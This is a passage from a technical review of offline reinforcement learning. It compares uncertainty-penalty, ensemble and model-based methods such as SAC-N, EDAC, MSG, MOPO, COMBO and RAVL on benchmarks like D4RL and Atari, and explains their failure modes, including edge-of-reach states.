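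The methods were first tested on two simple tasks, with five kinds of dataset for each. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes a few numbers. Both explicit methods did clearly better than CQL and BCQ on this task. In Catch, the agent observes small images, and each dataset had 2,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for Cartpole. The uncertainty penalty did badly on Catch, while deep-SPIBB roughly matched the built-in methods. The best version of deep-SPIBB beat the penalty on all ten kinds of dataset.

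The hardest test used Atari video games, with 1 percent of a standard dataset. Deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as high as plain imitation of the recorded behavior and about as high as CQL. The uncertainty penalty never matched imitation. Each game had only three runs, but a shortfall this consistent is hard to explain by chance.

### Why a stronger penalty can be less safe

Increasing the penalty can fail to fix a bad uncertainty estimate, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain. The penalized agent in effect maximizes the reward minus $\kappa u(s,a)$, where $u(s,a)$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. As $\kappa$ grows, the reward matters less, until the agent just picks the action with the lowest estimated uncertainty. If the estimate is too low for some unfamiliar action, the agent will choose that action.

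For example, suppose a well-documented action has an estimated value of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while an untried action has an estimated value of 0.9 and an uncertainty wrongly estimated at only 0.1. With a penalty weight of $\kappa$, their scores are $1-0.2\kappa$ and $0.9-0.1\kappa$. The agent picks the documented action if $\kappa$ is below 1 and the untried one if it is above 1, so adding caution makes the choice worse, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Raising $\kappa$ makes the agent less vulnerable to errors in the values but more vulnerable to errors in the uncertainties, and there may be no safe setting in between.

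The other three methods are safer at their strictest settings. CQL and BCQ then choose the action the behavior policy took most often, and deep-SPIBB copies the behavior policy exactly. If that policy was reasonable, as in a hospital's records, the agent will be reasonable too, however bad the uncertainty estimate. An estimate of the behavior policy can also be wrong, but predicting which action someone took in a given state is an ordinary classification problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect it to be easier than judging how unfamiliar a state and action are.

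Measuring uncertainty may not have contributed much to deep-SPIBB's success on Atari. In the game Seaquest, Brandfonbrener and colleagues dropped the state uncertainty and kept only $1/\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}$, which still beat an estimator trained on states and actions jointly. They concluded that the state uncertainty was either unimportant in this game or too poorly estimated to help. Without it, the limit on how far the learned policy can depart from the recorded behavior depends on the two policies and not on the amount of data, which makes the method a form of built-in pessimism. The Atari results are therefore better evidence for staying near recorded behavior than for measuring uncertainty.

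The best version of deep-SPIBB uses two budgets, one during training and another for the final policy. A small training budget and a larger final one often worked best, especially on harder games. With a training budget of zero, the agent learns the values of the behavior policy and then improves on that policy once. It never trains on the values of its own untested choices, so an overestimate is less likely to spread from step to step.

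### Taking the lowest of many value estimates

A year earlier, an explicit method had beaten CQL by a wide margin. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, started from soft actor-critic, or SAC, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as the forces at a robot's joints. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two values. An and colleagues simply increased the number of networks to $N$ and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, every network trains toward the same target,

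$$r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a').$$

The networks start from different random weights but fit the same data, so they tend to agree about recorded actions and disagree about others. Suppose their values for one action behave like $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest value then averages approximately

$$m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma ,$$

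where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The multiple of $\sigma$ is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.56 for ten and 3.0 for 500. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, since the lowest of several estimates is too low by as much as the highest is too high.

So SAC-N approximates a lower confidence bound, using the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. It is unusual among explicit methods because the designer sets the penalty by choosing the number of networks, $N$, before training. Increasing the penalty this way takes a lot of computation, since going from ten networks to 500 only doubles it.

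An and colleagues tested SAC-N on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its Gym portion has three simulated robots, each with six datasets that range from random movements to expert ones. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained by trial and error gets 100. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained agent about a third as good as the expert.

| Method | Average, all 18 datasets | Average, 3 medium datasets | Average, 3 expert datasets |
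|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | 56.1 | 102.7 |
| SAC (two networks) | 16.2 | 18.6 | 0.2 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 62.8 | 104.4 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 85.2 | 107.6 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 86.7 | 110.7 |

SAC-N outscores CQL by 22 points on the medium datasets but by only 3 on the expert ones. This is consistent with CQL's fixed penalty for departing from the behavior policy, which hurts performance little when that policy is already excellent and a lot when it is mediocre. An and colleagues also found that SAC-N chose a wider range of actions than CQL.

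Extra networks alone don't explain the gain. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 networks instead of two, its score on the medium dataset for the hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL was already pessimistic, so the extra networks may have made it too cautious.

### Why SAC-N needed up to 500 networks

Ten or twenty networks were enough for most of the other two robots' datasets, but the hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues traced the problem to networks whose values change in the same way as the action changes. Let $g_j$ be the slope of network $j$ at a recorded action, where all the networks agree. At an action a short distance $k$ away in direction $w$, the variance of their values is approximately

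$$k^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(w\cdot g_j\big).$$

If the networks' value estimates have nearly the same slope in some direction, the variance between them stays near zero as the agent's action moves that way. For example, if every network predicts the same gain from more force at the knee, the variance is near zero even for a force slightly beyond any in the data, and the agent can choose that force without a penalty. Adding networks makes it more likely that at least one has a different slope.

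Another solution, which takes less computation, is to make the slopes differ. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes similar slopes at recorded actions. It needed at most 50 networks and scored slightly higher than SAC-N on average. With 50 networks on the hopper's medium dataset, the score was 7.3 without the term and 101.6 with it. But the best strength for the term varied, and on the hopper's random dataset the term lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7.

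An and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement directly, on an expert dataset for a two-legged walker. This either made the values explode or pushed them far too low, because disagreement also rose on the recorded actions. In the strongest setting, the networks' estimates had a standard deviation of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the agent earned a return of 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the agent earned 5,236. A penalty steers the agent well only if uncertainty is low on familiar actions as well as high on unfamiliar ones.

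Small datasets were a weak point. In one D4RL task, a simulated hand must learn to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations, or 5,000 steps. SAC-N scored 9.5, well below imitation at 25.8. EDAC reached 52.1, but with the slope term 200 times as strong as the strongest setting for the walking robots. CQL scored 35.2 when An and colleagues ran it and 55.8 in its original paper, so it isn't clear whether EDAC or CQL did better. Most scores were close to zero on the other tasks with human demonstrations, such as hammering a nail.

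Other methods combined ideas from both routes. Bai and colleagues' Pessimistic Bootstrapping (2022) penalizes disagreement within an ensemble and, like CQL, also trains on sampled actions absent from the dataset. Li and colleagues' PessORL (2021) lowers the values of unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, so the agent heads back toward states in the dataset.

### How shared pessimism can turn into optimism

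*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identified a theoretical flaw in SAC-N. All of SAC-N's networks train toward one shared target that already includes the penalty. Networks extrapolate from their targets, so lowering a target in one place can raise a network's value estimate in another.

Pessimistic penalties on training targets can raise a model's predictions where there are no data. Suppose a model fits a straight line through targets $y_1$ at position 1 and $y_2$ at position 2. Its prediction at position 3, where there are no data, is $2y_2-y_1$. If penalties lower $y_1$ by 3 and $y_2$ by 1, that prediction rises by 1.

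Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out the general case for infinitely wide networks, where exact formulas exist. They compared two ways of training an ensemble whose lower confidence bound is the mean minus one standard deviation. With shared targets, each step adds a penalty, and extrapolation carries those penalties to other states and actions, sometimes with the sign reversed. With independent targets, each network trains toward $r+\gamma Q_j(s',a')$, using its own estimate of the next step's value. The penalty comes only at the end, when the standard deviation of the final values is subtracted from their mean. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the result can't exceed the ensemble's mean.

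A test of this used 1,000 simulations of a small random problem, with linear models and 25 recorded steps. Excluding runs in which the values diverged, 221 ended with a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one state and action.

The MSG algorithm trains each network in an ensemble on its own independent target. It chooses actions by the mean of the networks' value estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation (4 or 8 in the main experiments). SAC-N uses the minimum estimate instead, and by its formula, a penalty of 4 standard deviations would require about 19,000 networks.

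MSG did especially well in D4RL's mazes, where a four-legged robot must reach the opposite corner and gets a reward only on arrival. The training data shows the robot following arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine parts of different runs. The table gives scores for the larger mazes, with published results for CQL and for implicit Q-learning (IQL), a newer method with built-in pessimism.

| Maze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
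|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues chose MSG's settings separately for each maze, which somewhat inflates its results. The comparison between shared and independent targets is cleaner, because the programs differ by only two lines of code. The versions with shared targets failed completely in these mazes, whether they used four networks or 64.

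On the walking robots, sharing did less harm. A version that takes the minimum of four networks, as SAC-N would, matched MSG. But with 64 networks, its performance dropped sharply on seven of twelve datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. An and colleagues found that more networks helped, but they chose the number separately for each robot, so they could avoid numbers that worked badly.

MSG combines explicit uncertainty estimates with some built-in pessimism, through an optional CQL-style term. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested it on six mazes. The best 64-network version gave the term a weight of 0.5 or more in four mazes and 0.1 in another, and left it out in the sixth. The term can be necessary when the data contain only expert behavior, because an ensemble learns that an action is bad, or at least doubtful, by contrast with other data, and expert data offer little contrast. It can also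 be necessary for robots such as the hopper, whose movements are so chaotic that small errors grow quickly.

The networks also have to be separate. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that use less computation by sharing many weights among their members. These had worked well for classification, but they failed under most settings in the mazes.

### Better uncertainty estimates for images

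SAC-N takes the minimum across its networks separately for each action, so it can combine one network's low value for the first action with another's low value for the second. It is then too cautious in the same way as in the example of two drugs that every patient received together, where separate lower bounds gave a value of zero to a policy worth exactly 5 points.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by tracking which values rise and fall together. For each state, they collect the plausible combinations of values into an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose shape reflects those correlations, and score a policy by its worst case within it. Their fastest version replaces the ensemble with a single network with an added part that generates plausible variations. On a simulated lunar lander, this version took 0.10 seconds per round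 of training, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N.

They tested the methods on five Atari games.

| Game | SAC-N | CQL | IQL | Single-network ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 58 | 71 | 68 | 66 |
| Pong | 78 | 86 | 84 | 83 |
| Q*bert | 54 | 63 | 66 | 64 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 47 | 45 | 49 |
| Hero | 38 | 52 | 56 | 58 |

SAC-N scores lower than CQL in every game, the opposite of the result on walking robots. The ellipsoid closes most of the gap and beats CQL in three games, but those leads are small compared with the variation among the three runs, whose standard deviations were mostly between 4 and 8 points. Chenreddy and Delage also used published settings for the older methods without retuning them. The results suggest that better uncertainty estimates can help the explicit route match the built-in one on images, but not that they make it outperform the built-in one.

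Very small datasets remained difficult. With 1,000 recorded steps of CartPole, SAC-N averaged 76 and the ellipsoid methods 77 to 79. The behavior policies that produced the data averaged 90, so an agent that copied them well would have done better. With 10,000 steps, the ellipsoid methods reached 100. On the lunar lander, a better estimate helped even with 1,000 steps. The ellipsoid methods scored 97, compared with 69 for SAC-N and 89 for the behavior policies.

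### The ranking under equal tuning

For many of these scores, researchers trained agents with many settings, ran them in the simulator, and reported the settings that did best. Offline learning is supposed to work without such trials, and a hospital could not test dozens of treatment policies on patients this way. The practice also favors methods with more settings to adjust and researchers who spend longer adjusting them.

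Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, included the trial episodes used for tuning in their evaluation. For each of ten algorithms and nine D4RL datasets, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then repeatedly drew eight of the 20 and simulated a designer trying to find the best one in a limited number of trial episodes. Each trial gave the score of one episode, and the final result was the chosen policy's true average score.

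No algorithm did well on every dataset, but two stood out, ReBRAC and IQL, which both use built-in pessimism. ReBRAC had the best score at some trial budget on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. The comparison also included SAC-N and EDAC, but Jackson and colleagues recommended ReBRAC and IQL as the clearest baselines for future work. They left CQL out of the general-purpose algorithm they built afterward because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

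ReBRAC penalizes the distance between the agent's action and the recorded one in both the evaluation and improvement steps. It also uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, which is a small element of ensemble pessimism. IQL doesn't estimate the values of unrecorded actions. It learns what the better recorded actions achieve in each state, then imitates the record with more weight on those actions. The weight is $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is how much better an action is than the state's typical value and $\eta$ sets how selective the imitation is. With $\eta=3$, an action 0.5 better than the typical value gets a weight of 4.5, and one 0.5 worse gets 0.22.

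Jackson and colleagues then added IQL's weighted imitation to ReBRAC. Across the whole range of trial budgets, the combination beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. So the best model-free method in their study also used built-in pessimism.

More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopper were mediocre on average but occasionally had an excellent episode. As the simulated designer began testing candidates, it became more likely to prefer one of these policies, and the quality of its final choice temporarily fell. The optimizer's curse thus affects the choice among finished agents as well as the choice among actions.

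Work from 2026 still relies on the same built-in methods. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) adds a new component to ReBRAC and measures the gain over the original on four D4RL datasets. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), which argues that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount, uses CQL and IQL. It tunes IQL's settings on one group of datasets and tests them on 20 newly generated ones, which guards against settings that happen to suit a particular dataset.

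### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using CQL to represent built-in pessimism. SAC-N, an explicit method, beat CQL on the walking robots, but other built-in methods have since outperformed CQL too. IQL avoids one of CQL's problems. It needs no penalty on unrecorded actions because it doesn't use their values in training.

The uncertainty estimates also differed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' estimator measured whether a state looked unfamiliar and was trained without rewards, while SAC-N and MSG use disagreement among value estimates. An unfamiliar background in a game might raise the first kind of uncertainty without affecting the second. This may be why the uncertainty penalty did worse than imitation on Atari while SAC-N only trailed CQL, although the two studies used different games and amounts of data.

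Across the studies, explicit uncertainty estimates did best when the agent observed a few informative numbers and had a large or varied dataset, such as the walking-robot datasets, most of which contain a million steps. With images, the network must also learn which differences between states matter, and if it learns the wrong ones, its uncertainty estimate can be wrong in the same places as its values. Expert-only datasets are also hard for ensembles because they contain few bad actions to learn from. Staying near the recorded behavior works well on these datasets because the behavior is worth copying.

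MSG's maze results are the strongest evidence for explicit uncertainty estimates, because success there required departing from the recorded behavior. Jackson and colleagues did not include MSG among their ten algorithms, so their comparison doesn't show whether it would beat ReBRAC with the same tuning budget. They also allowed some trial episodes. For a designer who can't run any, a method that imitates the recorded behavior at its strictest setting is safer, provided that behavior was acceptable.

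## Does a learned model of the world know where it is wrong?

When an agent learns a simulator from fixed data and practices inside it, disagreement among several versions of the simulator tracks the simulator's errors fairly well, though less well once the agent has learned to exploit those errors. But disagreement doesn't reveal wrong values for the states where simulated practice stops, a separate problem that seems to cause most of the failures on the standard benchmarks.

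### Practicing inside a simulator

A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. After training one on its fixed data, an agent can start from a recorded state, choose an action, use the model to predict the result, and repeat for several steps. Researchers call this simulated run a rollout, and methods that train on rollouts "model-based".

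Rollouts let an agent learn about states and behavior missing from the record. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) recorded a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, as it learned to run, then replaced the rewards with new ones for both running and jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards. A standard model-based algorithm with no added caution averaged 2,971, while SAC, which learns values directly, averaged −3,588.

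The optimizer's curse applies to simulators too, because the policy with the highest simulated return may benefit from the simulator's mistakes. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a learned simulator without safeguards. The agents' real performance improved at first, but on three of the four robots it deteriorated quickly after a few hundred rounds of training.

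### A penalty or a hard stop

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the simulator may be wrong. The size of the penalty comes from comparing a policy's return in the simulator, $\hat J(\pi)$, with its true return, $J(\pi)$. Imagine running the policy in the simulator for some number of steps and in reality from then on. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one. Adding up the effects of all these replacements gives

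$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the states and actions come from the simulator. $G(s,a)$ is the average true value of the next states that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next states that really follow.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. So $G$ is at most $u(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, where $u(s,a)$ is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. MOPO therefore trains the agent on the reward

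$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent loses 0.45 in reward at any step where the model misplaces 5 percent of the probability. The penalized return never exceeds the true return. The agent falls short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's total penalty, which matches the limit Buckman and colleagues proved for full pessimism.

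In practice $u$ is unknown, so MOPO estimates it. It trains seven networks, each predicting the next state and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune $\lambda$ by trial. Still, on a task where a four-legged robot trained to run straight ahead must run at a 30-degree angle, MOPO averaged 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. It did much worse further from the data, averaging −503 at 90 degrees.

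MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance is above a threshold, the simulator moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. An agent under MOPO can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, but under MOReL the first such action ends the run.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with ample data, the limit on the loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter a region the simulator hasn't learned. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is at most $20\times0.9^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps before that happens. This is about 7 for $T=10$ and 0.1 for $T=50$. In their experiments, the return in the pessimistic simulator never substantially exceeded the real return.

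*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the hard stop. It ends rollouts in regions that a different kind of model flags as unreliable, and assigns a reward of zero from then on. Like shrinkage toward zero, this is pessimistic only if zero is a bad outcome in the task.

### COMBO's pessimism without error estimates

MOPO and MOReL both need an estimate of the model's error. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argued that such estimates are unreliable for deep networks and that model-based learning can do without them. COMBO extends CQL to simulated data, lowering Q-values on simulated steps and raising them on recorded ones. Its loss is

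$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions that the agent's policy visits in the simulator, and $d$ is their distribution in the record. The squared error is the same as in CQL, but it covers a mixture $d_f$ with a fraction $f$ of recorded data and $1-f$ of simulated data. With one table entry per state and action, the same calculation as for CQL gives

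$$Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)} .$$

Suppose half the training data is simulated ($f=0.5$) and the rollouts follow the agent's own policy. A state-action pair that occurs only in simulation then has $d=0$ and $d_f=\rho/2$, so its penalty is $2\alpha$. A pair that occurs only in the recorded data gets a bonus of $2\alpha$, and a pair equally common in both gets neither. CQL's penalty is unbounded for actions missing from the recorded data, while COMBO's can't exceed $\alpha/(1-f)$ because COMBO also fits its value estimates to targets on the simulated data.

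The formula has no term for the simulator's accuracy. Two simulated steps that are missing from the recorded data get the same penalty, even if the model predicts one perfectly and the other badly. Similarly, the penalty in CQL, a model-free method, doesn't depend on the amount of data.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO, like CQL, very probably underestimates the policy's average starting value if $\alpha$ is large enough. They also guarantee improvement over the behavior policy, up to an error with two main sources. The error from limited data is multiplied by $f$ and the error from a biased simulator by $1-f$, so the best mixture depends on how accurate the simulator is. They choose $\alpha$ and $f$ without trial episodes by taking the setting with the lowest difference between simulated and recorded Q-values.

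### The evidence for COMBO

The strongest results came from three tasks that differ from the recorded behavior. Two are the jumping and angled-running tasks from *MOPO*. In the third, a robot arm must close a door after training on data from opening it. The scores are success rates for the door task and average returns for the other two.

| Task | Best in the data | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
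| Half-cheetah jump | 1,809 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Closing a door | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

CQL's low scores on jumping and door closing suggest that the simulator matters when the task changes. To explain the lead over MOPO and MOReL, Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested MOPO's uncertainty estimate on the first two tasks. They scaled the estimates and the true model errors to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict the errors from the estimates. The predictions were poor on both tasks, and the researchers suggested that this might be the main reason the older methods scored lower.

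An experiment in *MOPO* counts against that explanation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues replaced the estimated error with the true error, which they could compute because the "real" environment was a computer simulation. On the jumping task, the agent with the true error scored 3,819, slightly below MOPO's 4,017 and far below COMBO's 5,309. So a better error estimate would probably not have closed the gap with COMBO. The regression also covered only MOPO's estimate, not the disagreement between networks that MOReL uses.

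On D4RL's walking robots, COMBO had the best score in 9 of 12 settings, not counting plain imitation, which scored 111.9 to COMBO's 111.1 on the hopper's mixture of medium and expert data. COMBO averaged 66.8 over the 12 settings, slightly ahead of MOReL at 64.4, with CQL at 54.9 and MOPO at 36.7. The scores for MOPO, MOReL and CQL came from their own papers, and MOReL used a newer version of the datasets with better data.

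COMBO had a clearer advantage on narrow image data. With only expert recordings of a robot arm opening a door, COMBO succeeded 96.7 percent of the time, while the other four methods, including one that penalizes uncertainty, never succeeded. When the data also included mediocre attempts, COMBO and the uncertainty-penalizing method both succeeded 100 percent of the time. Ensembles of Q-networks have similar trouble with expert-only data.

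### Which estimates track the simulator's errors?

MOPO's weak results could have come from its uncertainty estimate and settings. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six estimates, all computed from the same kind of ensemble. Suppose two networks predict a robot's next speed as 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. MOPO uses the larger of the two standard deviations, which here is 1, and ignores the disagreement between the predictions. MOReL uses the distance between the predictions, 6. The ensemble variance adds the average predicted variance, 1, to the variance of the two predictions, 9, for a total of 10. Its square root, the ensemble standard deviation, is about 3.2.

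Lu and colleagues tested the estimates in two ways. First, they trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets from the same robot. In the second, harder test, they trained agents in a simulator with no penalty and picked the five policies whose simulated returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed each simulated step in the real environment to see what would have happened. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when the estimate puts steps in the same order as the true error and 0 when there is no relation.

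| Estimate | Half-cheetah, other datasets | Half-cheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
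| One network against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in nearly every test, and the ensemble variance performed almost identically. The last two estimates, which compare whole predicted distributions, were close to useless on the half-cheetah. On that robot, even the good estimates became much less accurate for agents that had exploited the model, which are the agents the penalty has to restrain.

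These results are compatible with the poor linear fit in *COMBO*. MOPO's estimate ranked errors fairly well, but its linear correlation with them was only 0.42 to 0.48 for exploiting agents. The estimate's scale matters as well as its ranking because MOPO subtracts the estimate directly from the reward. Lu and colleagues also used ordinary D4RL datasets rather than the jumping and angled-running tasks, which require the agent to go further from its data.

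Uncertainty about the simulator differs from unfamiliarity with the input. Lu and colleagues tested how well each uncertainty estimate identified the 10 percent of steps with the largest model errors and, separately, the 10 percent furthest from the recorded data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 for errors and 0.79 for distance. It was sometimes low far from the data. If the model predicts well there, the low uncertainty is useful because it lets the agent use behavior that CQL would penalize. But networks can also treat very different inputs as alike, in which case the low uncertainty is a mistake.

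### What tuning gained

With better settings, MOPO's approach matched COMBO. Lu and colleagues first used one setup for all 12 D4RL settings, with the ensemble standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and a penalty weight that was adjusted automatically during training. This scored 49.0 on average, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO. They then searched for the best uncertainty estimate, penalty weight, rollout length and number of networks for each dataset, which raised the average to 65.2.

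Some gains were very large, such as the rise in score from 24.9 to 105.8 on the hopper's mixture of medium and expert data. The search often selected rollouts of 40 steps or more together with heavy penalties, although the usual advice is to keep rollouts short. Lu and colleagues found that errors come in spikes rather than building up steadily along a rollout, and that the simulation can return to realistic states after a spike. A long rollout is therefore usable if the penalty is large at the spikes.

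The selected penalty weights ran from 0.21 to 39, and no designer could guess the right one in advance. Finding it takes trial runs in the real environment, which is also an objection to tuning methods without a model. On simulated hand tasks with human demonstrations, the tuned method still scored well below CQL in most cases. On expert pen-turning data, it scored 50.6, compared with 107.0 for CQL. Lu and colleagues suspected that the simulator failed to capture rewards that rarely occur.

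*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which uses MOPO's reward penalty, notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains examples of it.

### What happens when the simulator is perfect

Simulator errors do not appear to be the main problem, because offline model-based methods can fail even with a perfect simulator. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. With no model error, the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and a newer method called MOBILE all become zero, so all three become the same unpenalized algorithm. On five of nine D4RL datasets, this algorithm scored more than 80 percent lower than MOBILE did with a learned model. On the hopper medium dataset, the score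 fell from 106.6 to 17.2.

The cause is that the rollouts are short. Designers usually stop them after a few steps to keep errors from accumulating, so some states can be reached only at the last step. Sims and colleagues call these "edge-of-reach" states.

In a hypothetical corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, an agent can stay or move one position to the right. Every recorded run starts at position 0. No position gives a reward, so every true value is zero. Each rollout lasts two steps.

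1. The agent can reach position 2 only at the end of a rollout, so it never tries an action from there.
2. Training updates the Q-values at positions 0 and 1, where the agent does act. It never updates the Q-values at position 2.
3. The target for moving right from position 1 still includes the value at position 2. If the network's untrained guess for that value is 5 and $\gamma=0.9$, the Q-value of the move becomes 4.5.
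4. The target for moving right from position 0 then becomes 4.05, and the agent heads right to collect a reward that doesn't exist.

More rollouts don't help, because they all stop at position 2 or earlier. With a neural network, the error can also grow. Suppose the network extrapolates by setting the value at position 2 to 1.2 times the value at position 1. Each round of training then multiplies both values by $0.9\times1.2=1.08$, and after 100 rounds they are about 2,200 times as large. The same failure occurs in learning without a model, except that here it starts from states where the agent has never acted.

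Sims and colleagues found strong signs that this happens in the benchmarks. With a learned simulator and no penalty, Q-values on one dataset grew past ten billion. At $\gamma=0.99$, values that large would require rewards of around a hundred million per step, but the simulated rewards were below 10 and no higher than the real ones.

Sims and colleagues also built a small task in which a point moves around a plane, with perfect dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The trained agent ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 percent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

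### Measuring uncertainty in the values

Their remedy, RAVL, drops the penalty on simulator error and takes the lowest value from an ensemble of Q-networks, as SAC-N and EDAC do. The effect differs because RAVL's Q-networks also train on rollouts of the agent's own policy, which include the actions it tends to choose. Their estimates therefore differ mainly at states where rollouts end, so taking the lowest one leaves the agent free to depart from recorded behavior elsewhere.

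With perfect dynamics, RAVL scored 101.6 on the hopper medium dataset and at least 76 on all nine datasets. It also did well with learned simulators. The table averages the scores that Sims and colleagues list for 12 D4RL datasets.

| Method | Source of caution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lowered Q-values, no simulator | 61.6 |
| COMBO | Lowered Q-values on simulated data | 66.8 |
| MOPO | Estimated simulator error | 70.3 |
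| EDAC | Disagreement among Q-networks, no simulator | 76.0 |
| RAVL | Disagreement among Q-networks, with a simulator | 77.3 |
| MOBILE | Estimated simulator error | 80.0 |

MOPO's average score is nearly twice what *COMBO* reported, and it now beats COMBO in 9 of 12 settings. COMBO's scores are unchanged from its original paper, so newer datasets may explain part of the reversal. Even so, *COMBO*'s D4RL results no longer support the claim that estimating model error is a handicap.

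Sims and colleagues suggest that penalties on simulator error help by accident, even if that error isn't the main problem. Simulators tend to be less certain far from the recorded data, where most edge-of-reach states also lie. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's Q-networks was 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49. These correlations support the explanation, but they are low enough that the two estimates often differ. As simulators improve, the penalty will shrink while the edge-of-reach states remain, so a method that relies on the penalty could get worse.

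The perfect-dynamics experiment is less informative about COMBO, whose penalty doesn't depend on model error and so would not vanish with perfect dynamics. Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail too, because its theory also assumes rollouts of unlimited length, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

Estimates of simulator error can still be useful alongside RAVL. Sims and colleagues point out that simulators for the standard benchmarks are already very accurate over short rollouts. On harder tasks with images, they got better results by keeping a penalty on simulator error alongside the ensemble of Q-networks. The penalty is based on an estimate of whether the simulator predicts the right next state, while the ensemble is used to estimate whether the agent has learned what that state is worth.

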